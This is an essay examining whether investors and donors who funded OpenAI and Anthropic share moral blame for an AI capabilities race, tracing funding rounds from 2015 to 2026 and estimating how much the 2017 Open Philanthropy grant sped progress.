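# Moral responsibility of investors and philanthropic funders in the race to build more capable AI

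## Who paid for the frontier labs, and what blame requires

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Google owns DeepMind and pays for its work. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a parent company, so they needed money from outsiders. Their first funders were donors and wealthy individuals, several of whom said they were worried about what advanced AI might do. Venture capital funds and the largest technology companies followed, and the general public could buy shares in Anthropic when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

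Critics of these funders argue that their money started or intensified a race in which each lab hurries because the others do, and that they therefore share the blame for the resulting danger. Defenders reply that the labs would have found the money elsewhere, or that money from cautious funders improved a situation that would have arisen anyway. Judging between these views requires a record of who paid what and a reasonably precise account of what makes a person blameworthy for something other people do.

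### The money, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, one of them, urged the others to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave, according to OpenAI (2024), which described the founders' emails after he sued. The actual donations were far smaller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts them at about $137 million over the first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk. TechStory, working from tax filings, puts the total at $133.2 million through 2021. OpenAI's own figures, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, are consistent with Musk giving about a third. However, AP (2026), reporting from the trial of his lawsuit, says he gave about $38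 million, which would be closer to 28 percent. The total is therefore fairly certain, and Musk gave somewhere between a quarter and a third of it.

The other donors were a small group. The Verge Today's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists among them the foundations of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, along with Amazon Web Services and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Moskovitz, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership on safety that came with a board seat. If the payments came on schedule, they made up more than a fifth of the $137 million.

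Donations soon fell short of what OpenAI's plans required. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do) would cost billions of dollars a year. In 2018 they sought $100 million and raised just under $50 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, a company whose investors could earn returns up to a ceiling while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. AI Law Wiki dates Microsoft's $1 billion investment to the same year, and Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft had put in $13 billion by October 2024.

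Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sold shares from the start. Young companies usually do this in lettered rounds, selling new shares to invited investors at a price that implies a value for the whole company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A, and Anthropic (2021) named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Bankman-Fried, who by then headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B, which Anthropic announced when it had about 40 staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the round to 29 April 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, its balance sheet showed an Anthropic holding of $500 million. If all of that went into the Series B, Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 86 percent of the round.

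From 2023 the sums were much larger. Amazon's total is the hardest to establish, because the company pays in instalments and sources count at different dates. Fortune (2026) reported about $8 billion and then a further $5 billion, which together match the $13 billion that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* takes from Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites an Amazon quarterly report that lists $18 billion. One more $5 billion instalment would explain the gap. The clearest figure for Google is the size of its stake. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives it 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing, compared with 14.7 percent for Amazon. Anthropic also has more than 400 venture investors, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here’s who’s getting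 the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*.

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its largest round, $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to $50 billion, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of this depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each, so three companies account for $110 billion of the round. In November, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) described the first instalment of a further round, from investors including SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Within a week, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported a total of $15 billion, half of what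 the company first sought.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H in May 2026 and went public in November. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion from the public offering, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It also reported raising another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately at the same price.

| Date | Lab | Who paid | Amount | Form | Source |
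|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | OpenAI | Musk, Hoffman, Moskovitz and others | About $137 million | Donations | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years (probably within the total above) | Grant | Open Philanthropy |
| From 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion at first, $13 billion by October 2024 | Investment in the for-profit arm | AI Law Wiki; Fortune |
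| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt and others | $124 million | Series A | Anthropic |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn and others | $580 million | Series B | Anthropic |
| From 2023 | Anthropic | Amazon | $18 billion by October 2026 | Convertible notes and non-voting shares | EconoTimes; Fortune |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic | Google | 13.7 percent holding | Non-voting shares | Asianet Newsable |
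| October 2024 | OpenAI | Thrive Capital (lead), Microsoft, Nvidia and others | $6.6 billion at $157 billion | Private round | Fortune |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Lightspeed Venture Partners (lead) | $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion | Private round | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion committed at $852 billion | Private round | OpenAI; Bloomberg |
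| May 2026 | Anthropic | Series H investors | $65 billion at $965 billion | Series H | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | SoftBank, MGX and others | $15 billion so far at $1.25 trillion | Private round | Asianet Newsable |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Public investors | $93.5 billion at $83 a share | Stock market listing | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC | $26.0 billion at $83 a share | Private sale alongside the listing | Anthropic |

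OpenAI's early donations and Anthropic's first two funding rounds add up to about $841 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic alone took in during one week of November 2026. The amounts alone don't show which money mattered more, because a lab's existence can depend on a small sum, while a large investment may only replace an offer from somebody else.

Several funders have also backed both rivals. Moskovitz's money went to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and so did Bankman-Fried's. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both companies.

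### Five kinds of funder

A donor gets no share of any later profit but can gain influence, through a board seat or by being listened to, and progress on a cause. Musk complained about this arrangement in court: "I was a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. The nonprofit that the donors funded now owns about 26 percent of OpenAI's business, worth roughly $130 billion on paper according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, but the donors have no claim on that stake.

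Early private investors, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, buy shares with their own money before the company has much to sell. When the two invested in Anthropic, its chief executive said the company expected to concentrate on research for the time being. Such investors pay a low price because they run a high risk of losing everything, and they answer to nobody else for the decision.

Venture funds invest money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families. Their managers buy shares in young companies and have to return the money with a profit, usually within about ten years. The managers typically keep a fee and part of the gains. Besides cash, a well-known fund gives a company contacts, and its backing encourages others to invest. The returns can be very large. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that the investment firm Iconiq has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic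 since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion. Even so, no single fund owns more than 5 percent of the company. Since managers owe their own investors a return, a fund has less freedom than a private individual to give up profit for the sake of caution.

A strategic partner invests in a lab and also sells it computing power or sells its models. Computing power is the main thing a frontier lab buys. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, more than on anything else. An announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, mentions agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

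Amazon's terms show that much of the return on such a deal can come from outside the shares. Amazon invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares, and it has no votes and no board seat. But Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, whether or not it uses that much, according to NDTV Profit. That is about six times what Amazon had invested by October. Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of its revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop competing models.

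Public shareholders buy shares on an exchange, directly or through a fund. Those who bought in Anthropic's offering mostly paid the company itself, while those who bought from another holder the next day paid that holder. Shareholders get a claim on future profits but very little say, because Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. Many never chose to invest in AI, because their pension or index fund did it for them. OpenAI is not yet listed, but its March round included more than $3 billion from individuals through their banks, and the University of California's investment office also took part.

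A funder of any of the five kinds can be safety-motivated, meaning that its stated reason for paying was to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The definition relies on the stated reason because other people can check what a funder said more easily than what it wanted. Open Philanthropy meets this definition as a donor. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought a stake in Anthropic with the declared aim of maintaining ethical commitments, so it seems to have invested for a donor's purpose.

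### What a capabilities race is

A capabilities race is competition in which each lab advances or releases systems sooner than it otherwise would because its rivals might get there first. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March and plans six months of testing, but releases it in May after hearing that a competitor will release something similar in June. The race has shortened testing by four months. Without any race, the same lab might still have released in May because the tests went well and customers were waiting, so rapid progress alone is weak evidence of a race.

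People in the field worried early about a race to build AI. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But according to OpenAI, when Musk left in 2018 he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In 2026 OpenAI announced that its $122 billion would "accelerate the next phase of AI".

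Faster AI development is a moral worry because some precautions take calendar time, not because speed is wrong in itself. Researchers have to find out how to make a system reliably do what its developers intend, testers have to look for dangerous behaviour, and legislatures have to write rules. If extra money brings a dangerous capability forward by a year and this work does not speed up to match, there is a year less to prepare for it. Competition adds a second problem. A lab that would prefer to be careful may conclude that care would only give the lead to a less careful lab, and if every lab reasons this way, they all move faster than any of them wanted.

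But the benefits also come sooner. If AI speeds up medical research, a year's delay means the deaths of people whom an earlier treatment would have saved. OpenAI argues in its March announcement that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to give people useful systems early. Which effect is larger depends on how large the dangers are and how much preparation an extra year would allow, and informed people disagree widely on both points. The question of blame arises only if the race adds a serious risk, so someone who thinks the dangers are negligible will find nothing here to blame funders for.

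Funders can raise the overall pace of progress, and they can also create a new competitor or help a trailing lab catch up. A donor who helps found a lab may add little to the pace that year but still increase the number of companies racing.

### What blame requires

Being "responsible" for a harm can mean having helped cause it, being to blame for it, being legally liable for it, or having a duty to repair it. Each can be present without the others, but arguments about AI funders often shift from one meaning to another. Suppose a man lends his car to a friend with a clean driving record, who then runs someone over. The lender is causally responsible in part, since the accident would not have happened without the loan. Few would blame him, because he had no reason to expect it, but in some places the law would still make him liable as the car's owner. He may also feel, with some justification,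 that he ought to help the victim, whatever a court decides.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit purpose for which he had given his money. He lost because he had sued too late, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, and that outcome leaves open whether anybody behaved badly. Musk also told the court that OpenAI had used his $38 million to create what became an $800 billion company. That is a claim of causal responsibility, and a donor who makes it when the company looks successful can hardly withdraw it if the company turns out to have done harm.

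Moral philosophers differ on the details of blame, but most accounts use some version of four conditions.

The first condition is contribution, meaning that the person's act helped cause the harm or made it more likely. Likelihood matters for AI because the harms that critics fear most have not happened and may never happen. One can blame a funder for imposing a risk, if the risk was real and the other conditions hold, just as one can blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Philosophers dispute whether a contribution counts when someone else would have made it anyway.

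The person must also have known what they were doing, or have been in a position to know. Ignorance is no excuse if it results from carelessness. Blame depends on the evidence available when the person paid, so a cheque written in 2016 and a share bought in 2026 need separate judgements.

The third condition is control, which has two senses for funders. To be to blame for paying, a funder must have been able to refuse. Nearly all of them could have, except people whose pension fund chose for them. The quite different second sense is control over what the lab did with the money. A funder without it can still be to blame for paying, just as one can be to blame for handing car keys to a drunk. But a funder who could have slowed a lab down and did nothing must also answer for that inaction. Knowledge and control are the oldest conditions on the list. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics*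 that people deserve praise and blame for voluntary acts, and that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary.

Last, blame requires that the person had no adequate justification. Someone who knowingly and freely contributes to a harm may still have acted rightly if the alternative was worse, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient to treat a serious illness. A justification differs from an excuse, which admits that the act was wrong but denies that the person was at fault. The two main defences of AI funders fit this distinction only roughly. "We could not have known" is an excuse, while "a more careful lab at the frontier was better than none" is a justification that depends on whether the lab was in fact more careful and whether that helped.

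Different kinds of funder meet each of these conditions to different degrees. The early donors gave little by later standards, but some had thought about the dangers for years. Amazon has invested a great deal but has no votes. A person with a few Anthropic shares in a retirement account has contributed almost nothing and may not know they own them.

The later sections cover these conditions and what follows if they are met. Contribution and control come first, in general and then for corporate partners and venture funds, because if a funder's money made no difference to the race, much of the case against that funder fails. Next come the justification that safety-minded backing made the race safer, and then when financing makes someone a party to another's wrong. The discussion of knowledge covers what early funders could have foreseen and how a financial stake can distort a funder's judgement.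 The sections on later donations and on selling shares discuss the duty to repair.

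## How much a funder's money speeds up a race

A funder contributes to a capabilities race only if some AI capability arrives sooner because of the payment. This depends on how the lab used the money, how its work affected the rest of the field, and whether it would have found the money elsewhere. Funders and their critics disagree most about the last of these.

Additionality is the share of a contribution that the recipient would not have got from someone else. If a donor gives a lab $10 million and the lab would otherwise have raised $8 million of it from other people, the additionality is 0.2. The replaceability defence is the claim that a funder did no harm because others would have supplied the money anyway, meaning that additionality was close to zero. The claim about additionality is factual, and one can check it against the fundraising record before asking whether it would excuse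 anyone.

### From payment to acceleration

Labs spend most of their money on researchers and computing time. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which compiles the nonprofit's tax filings, shows that OpenAI had 113 employees in 2018 and spent $51.5 million, including $15.4 million on pay and benefits. Computing probably accounts for much of the rest. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that Amazon supplied OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, and that in 2016 Altman negotiated a further $50 million from Microsoft as a donation over three years.

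Computing time then has to produce results. In 2017 OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, which it thought would take 10,000 servers. Microsoft's cloud executives decided they would lose too much money on the deal, so OpenAI bought computing time from Google instead. In 2018 its system beat a team of players who ranked in the top 0.05 percent.

Good results attract more capital. In January 2018 a Microsoft executive told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at the company to sponsor a bigger deal, and the head of Microsoft's AI research wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had come to think OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising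 than the alternatives.

Finally, rivals respond to each other's progress. Scott wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, and Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest. Google's progress therefore helped bring money to OpenAI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes messages from 2022 in which OpenAI's leaders worried about a smaller competitor, Stability AI. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, objected to the idea of responding to Stability's upcoming release by getting a similar model out within a couple of weeks "at any cost". The messages show that OpenAI's leaders felt pressure to hurry, but not that they gave in to it.

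A funder's money may not speed up the race. The experiments it pays for may not work, another lab may publish the same result a month later, or rivals may already be going as fast as they can.

### An estimate for the 2017 grant

A simple formula puts the steps together:

time gained = additionality × (grant ÷ the lab's yearly spending) × the share of the lab's progress that moves the whole field

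The middle term converts money into time. A grant equal to the lab's yearly spending pays for one more year of its work. The last term is needed because much of a lab's work has no effect on when the field as a whole reaches a given capability. If a year of the lab's work brings that date forward by five weeks, the share is about a tenth.

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI's tax filings show that it spent $28.7 million that year, so the grant equaled about 382 days of spending. People often cite a rougher figure of about $32 million, calculated from cloud computing costs of $7.9 million that were supposedly a quarter of the total. Nobody has measured how much of OpenAI's progress advanced the field as a whole, so the table shows a range of guesses.

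| Share of OpenAI's progress that moves the field | Time gained at additionality 0.1 | Time gained at additionality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 days | 19 days |
| 10 percent | 4 days | 38 days |
| 25 percent | 10 days | 95 days |
| 100 percent | 38 days | 382 days |

With a share of 10 percent, the grant brought the field forward by between four days and five and a half weeks. These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI's spending rose quickly while Open Philanthropy was paying the grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) sets out payments of $10 million a year for three years. The first payment covered 35 percent of a year's spending at the 2017 rate, but the second covered only 19 percent at the 2018 rate. If the third payment covered no more than the second, the whole grant paid for about 0.74 years of work, and each figure in the table falls by roughly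 30 percent.

Later growth in a lab's spending could shrink the effect much further. If reaching some capability takes a fixed total amount of spending, an extra $30 million early on brings the date forward only by the time the lab would take to spend $30 million at the rate it has reached by then. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. At that rate, $30 million lasts less than eight hours, even before allowing for additionality and for the share that advances the field.

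But that calculation treats early and late dollars as equivalent, and early money can also affect when later money arrives. If a grant leads to a result that brings the first billion-dollar investment forward by a month, everything that follows from the investment may also come a month sooner, and that gain doesn't shrink as spending grows. The formula also leaves out rivals' responses, unless its last term is allowed to exceed 100 percent. The estimate is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. Someone who thinks the grant sped up AI by a year has to believe either that almost none of the money was replaceable and OpenAI's progress was effectively the field's progress, or that the grant had large effects that didn't come from the cash.

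### Where else OpenAI could have found the money

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it in an online discussion. He said he had reviewed communications from 2016 and talked to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time and joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. Moskovitz concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. He thought the other early donors might instead have given more. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start.

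He is clearly right on this last point, since OpenAI had existed for more than a year when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. But critics mostly imagine that, without the grant, OpenAI would have survived with less money or had to accept worse terms. One asked why OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it had an equally good offer from someone else. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give board seats to major backers, and that Altman had presented the grant as an invitation to join in rather than as a way out of a bad deal. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's account, in which OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger grant.

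Another critic argued that success in research is partly a matter of chance, and that more money lets a lab keep trying for longer. To use made-up numbers, if each of OpenAI's attempts cost $1 million and had a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment, 100 attempts would give it a 63 percent chance of success. An extra $30 million would raise that to 73 percent. If OpenAI could already afford 1,000 attempts, the same $30 million would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point. The argument is therefore strong only if OpenAI was short of money.

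Moskovitz objected that the model made success all or nothing. A lab with disappointing results needs only enough money to carry on, perhaps $30 million at a low valuation rather than $1 billion at once, and a modest result can be enough to raise it. He had seen this as a board member of Vicarious, an AI research company that repeatedly raised money because investors liked its story and it was reaching smaller milestones. He also pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which OpenAI could in theory have drawn on.

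The pledges turned out to be unreliable. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter but stopped in 2017, according to The Mendocino Voice. His donations had been twice Open Philanthropy's per year. When he left the board in 2018, OpenAI announced that he would continue to fund it, but he did not, according to Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he did keep paying the rent on its offices until 2020. The Verge Today quotes Altman's testimony that OpenAI was left with "an extremely short runway of cash". In a 2022 message to colleagues, which Heath reproduces, Altman recalled that Reid Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would".

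Altman had a reason to overstate in his testimony how hard it had been to raise donations, because he was defending OpenAI's decision to take on investors and that difficulty helped justify it. The message about Hoffman is better evidence because he wrote it privately, years before the trial.

Musk's withdrawal is also the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when a major funder leaves. OpenAI survived, and its spending rose by 80 percent between 2017 and 2018. This is limited evidence that funders are replaceable, because OpenAI may have depended on another large philanthropic funder. Moskovitz's foundation was among the main donors in 2018. Open Philanthropy had paid $20 million by the end of that year if its grant arrived on schedule, and OpenAI had only $18.9 million in cash left. Open Philanthropy may have paid more. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a supplement to its tax return, lists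 a $20 million pledge that OpenAI received in 2018. The amount equals the last two years of the grant, but the note doesn't identify the donor.

Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to find other money, spend less, or turn to investors sooner. At its 2018 rate of spending, $30 million would last about seven months, so in Moskovitz's alternative OpenAI would have sought investment perhaps half a year earlier. The court documents suggest that this could have worked, depending on the timing. Microsoft was unenthusiastic in January 2018, but by that November, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Scott was telling Nadella about the commercial possibilities of OpenAI's new structure. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla also invested $50 million after Musk backed out. But Fortune's *OpenAI's original VC bet* notes that this was twice as large as any initial investment he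 had made in 40 years, so there can't have been many investors ready to do the same.

If an earlier search for investors had succeeded, the grant might have slowed OpenAI down by delaying its move to commercial funding. Moskovitz has said he hopes this is what happened. If the search had failed, OpenAI would have had to cut back, so the grant sped it up. The evidence supports his view that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but it gives much weaker support to the view that the grant made no difference to the pace of its work.

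### Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, thinks the company would have raised as much without him, possibly at a higher valuation. He has said publicly that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capital funds back Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI employees. As he understands it, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive of venture funds to play a large part in their early strategy.

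A critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time getting started without Tallinn and Moskovitz, especially if the community of people worried about AI risk had also refused to help. Many of the people Anthropic wanted to hire belonged to that community, and they could take its first investors as a sign that the company was serious about safety. Tallinn conceded that this might have helped with early recruiting, though he wasn't sure. The critic acknowledged that by 2021 venture funds were probably interested enough to supply a few hundred million dollars.

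So they roughly agree about the cash but disagree more about the endorsement. Tallinn's account is plausible, because the founders had helped build some of the best-known AI systems of the time and the round was only $124 million. But he is an interested party, and Anthropic never had to accept the offers he describes. The 2022 Series B is a harder case, because without Bankman-Fried's companies, Anthropic would probably have had to raise roughly $500 million from others. Other investors may have stayed away because he was taking most of the shares, or because they weren't willing to pay that much for such a small company.

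Even if Tallinn is right that other investors would have replaced his money, Anthropic's ownership would have been different, and a venture fund might have pressed it to sell products sooner. His defence is therefore strongest if he claims only that Anthropic would have raised as much without him. He cannot easily say both that his investment made no difference and that it spared Anthropic pressure from venture funds.

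### Early money, endorsement and talent

Early money can matter more than late money because fewer people are willing to fund a lab before it has a product or an impressive result, so each funder is harder to replace. A given sum also covers a larger part of the budget. In 2017, $10 million was equal to 30 percent of the OpenAI nonprofit's income, although Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with the proportion of funding it was providing because OpenAI had other significant sources. Early money can also keep a lab going until it has something to show larger investors. Altman told Musk in 2023 that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk's help. Altman was trying to placate an angry former colleague, but the same claim would be implausible if made about an investor who joined in 2026.

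However, looking only at the labs that succeeded can make early money seem more important than it is. Vicarious also had early money and investors who kept returning, but it later moved into robotics and did not become a frontier lab. A funder choosing between young AI companies in 2017 could not assume that a grant to any one of them would lead to a billion-dollar investment. The average effect of early money is smaller than its effect at OpenAI appears to have been.

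Late investment isn't always replaceable. When a round falls short of its target, each investor provides money the company mostly wouldn't have raised otherwise, although few single investors can cover more than a small part of a budget of tens of billions of dollars. But when a company turns investors away, one more buyer of its new shares adds almost nothing, and a person who buys existing shares from another holder doesn't pay the company at all.

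A funder's name can help a lab more than the money does. Altman testified that when Musk left, OpenAI lost his donations and also faced doubts about whether it could raise money without him. Suppliers also valued famous backers. In 2017 the Microsoft executive who rejected the Dota 2 deal as too expensive still thought that an association with Altman and Musk would help Microsoft's cloud business.

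Critics of the 2017 grant similarly argue that Open Philanthropy, by funding OpenAI, signalled to people worried about AI risk that the lab was a good place to work, and discouraged some of them from criticising it in public. One participant in these debates, who on the whole defended the grant, guessed that the work of such people at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the money itself had a tiny effect by comparison, and that most of these people would have worked there without the grant, so Open Philanthropy was responsible for only a small part of the speed-up they caused.

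The tax filings allow a rough check on whether talent could outweigh $30 million. OpenAI's average cost per employee in 2018 was about $136,000. At that rate, ten researchers who joined because of an endorsement and stayed for three years would have cost about $4 million, or about $16 million if each had earned as much as OpenAI's highest-paid researcher. Their work would have mattered more than the cash only if they were worth considerably more to the lab than it paid them, which is quite possible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft calculated that taking on the company's team would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire, mostly because it would have had to match the shares they stood to lose. Still, the guess of six months to three years isn't based on a calculation, and it would be a mistake to put it into the formula as if it were.

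### When every funder expects to be replaced

Suppose a lab needs $100 million, and fifteen investors are each willing to put in $10 million. The lab accepts ten and keeps five in reserve. If any one of the ten had refused, the lab would have replaced them with someone from the reserve, so each investor's additionality is zero. But if all fifteen had refused, the lab would have got nothing, so the additionality of the group is 100 percent. Adding up the individual figures therefore gives a total effect of zero, even though the investors' money paid for the whole lab.

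In this example, the defence holds for up to five refusals and fails from the sixth. Whether it holds for a real funder depends on how many others would refuse in the same circumstances. If the funders who worry about AI risk talk to each other, rely on the same advisers and read the same arguments, they will tend to decide alike, so one refusal is likely to come with several more. But if enough other investors don't share the worry, even a joint refusal would only change who owned the lab, which is roughly Tallinn's position.

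Tallinn called the criticism fair if his choice is judged as a policy that similar people would also follow, rather than as a single act, and he noted that Moskovitz had in practice followed much the same policy. But he added that the world he imagines in which he declined to invest isn't obviously better. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, did decline to invest in Anthropic, but he doubts that anyone's choice tells us much about other people's, because people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethical views and their trust in the founders. He declined partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or let a financial interest bias what he thought and said about the company.

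The formula also leaves out the time it takes to replace a funder. If a lab would have needed three months to find someone else to provide the same amount, the original funder's money saved it up to three months, even though the money was fully replaceable.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence on whether a funder's money added to what a lab would have raised anyway would be a record of the offers the lab turned down. For OpenAI, that record would be its fundraising correspondence from 2016 and 2017, including any budget its leaders drew up in case Open Philanthropy said no. Musk's lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's correspondence public, but GeekWire notes that the documents are a partial selection that his side filed to support his claims. For Anthropic, written offers from venture funds in early 2021 would confirm Tallinn's account, while evidence that such funds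 had refused the founders would seriously weaken it.

The effect of an endorsement is harder to establish, but one could ask the first fifty or so employees of each lab what other jobs they were considering and whether who the funders were affected their choice. Emails written at the time would be more reliable than recollections, since people who have become rich or disillusioned may remember their reasons differently.

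Researchers can't tell from fundraising records how much a lab's progress sped up the whole field. They would need internal documents from its competitors, showing whether Google, for example, changed its budgets or release dates because of something OpenAI did. Scott's 2019 email is evidence of this kind from Microsoft, and it became public only because of an antitrust case against Google.

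## What control a grant or a share gives

When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with the lab rather than from paying for AI research, and that the case for the grant depended on this. This is an example of the influence defence, which holds that a funder's money may speed a lab up a little but also buys a say in how carefully the lab works, and that the gain in safety outweighs the loss of time. The defence succeeds only if the funder had real influence and used it to make the lab safer than it would otherwise have been.

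### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

The grant's three yearly payments were general support, which a recipient can normally spend as it chooses. As a director, Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings, where he would argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause, and high-quality basic research.

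Open Philanthropy reasoned that the few companies at the front of AI research, most clearly OpenAI and DeepMind, would largely determine whether safety research became a respectable career and whether people could do it well. It was also betting on AI arriving early. If AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk, so Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

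Open Philanthropy did not expect to agree with OpenAI about everything. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought labs might have to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but said it wouldn't be surprised by new ones.

Open Philanthropy also set itself questions for judging the result:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
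- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues about AI risk?

Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and more deeply after three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, or Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

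### What the board seat achieved

None of these reviews appears on Open Philanthropy's page about the grant. The public evidence is mostly general remarks by the people responsible for the grant.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that some of his grants do harm, giving the OpenAI grant as an example. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He thought it was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place would have been. He said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time" and that this had brought benefits, but he didn't name any. He also credited OpenAI with setting important precedents. He may have been thinking of its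 2018 charter or its 2019 decision to release the language model GPT-2 in stages over worries about misuse. Both date from his time on the board, but neither shows what he contributed.

Moskovitz has written that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. In the same online discussion, someone recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. This second account is hearsay, though it fits with Moskovitz's caution.

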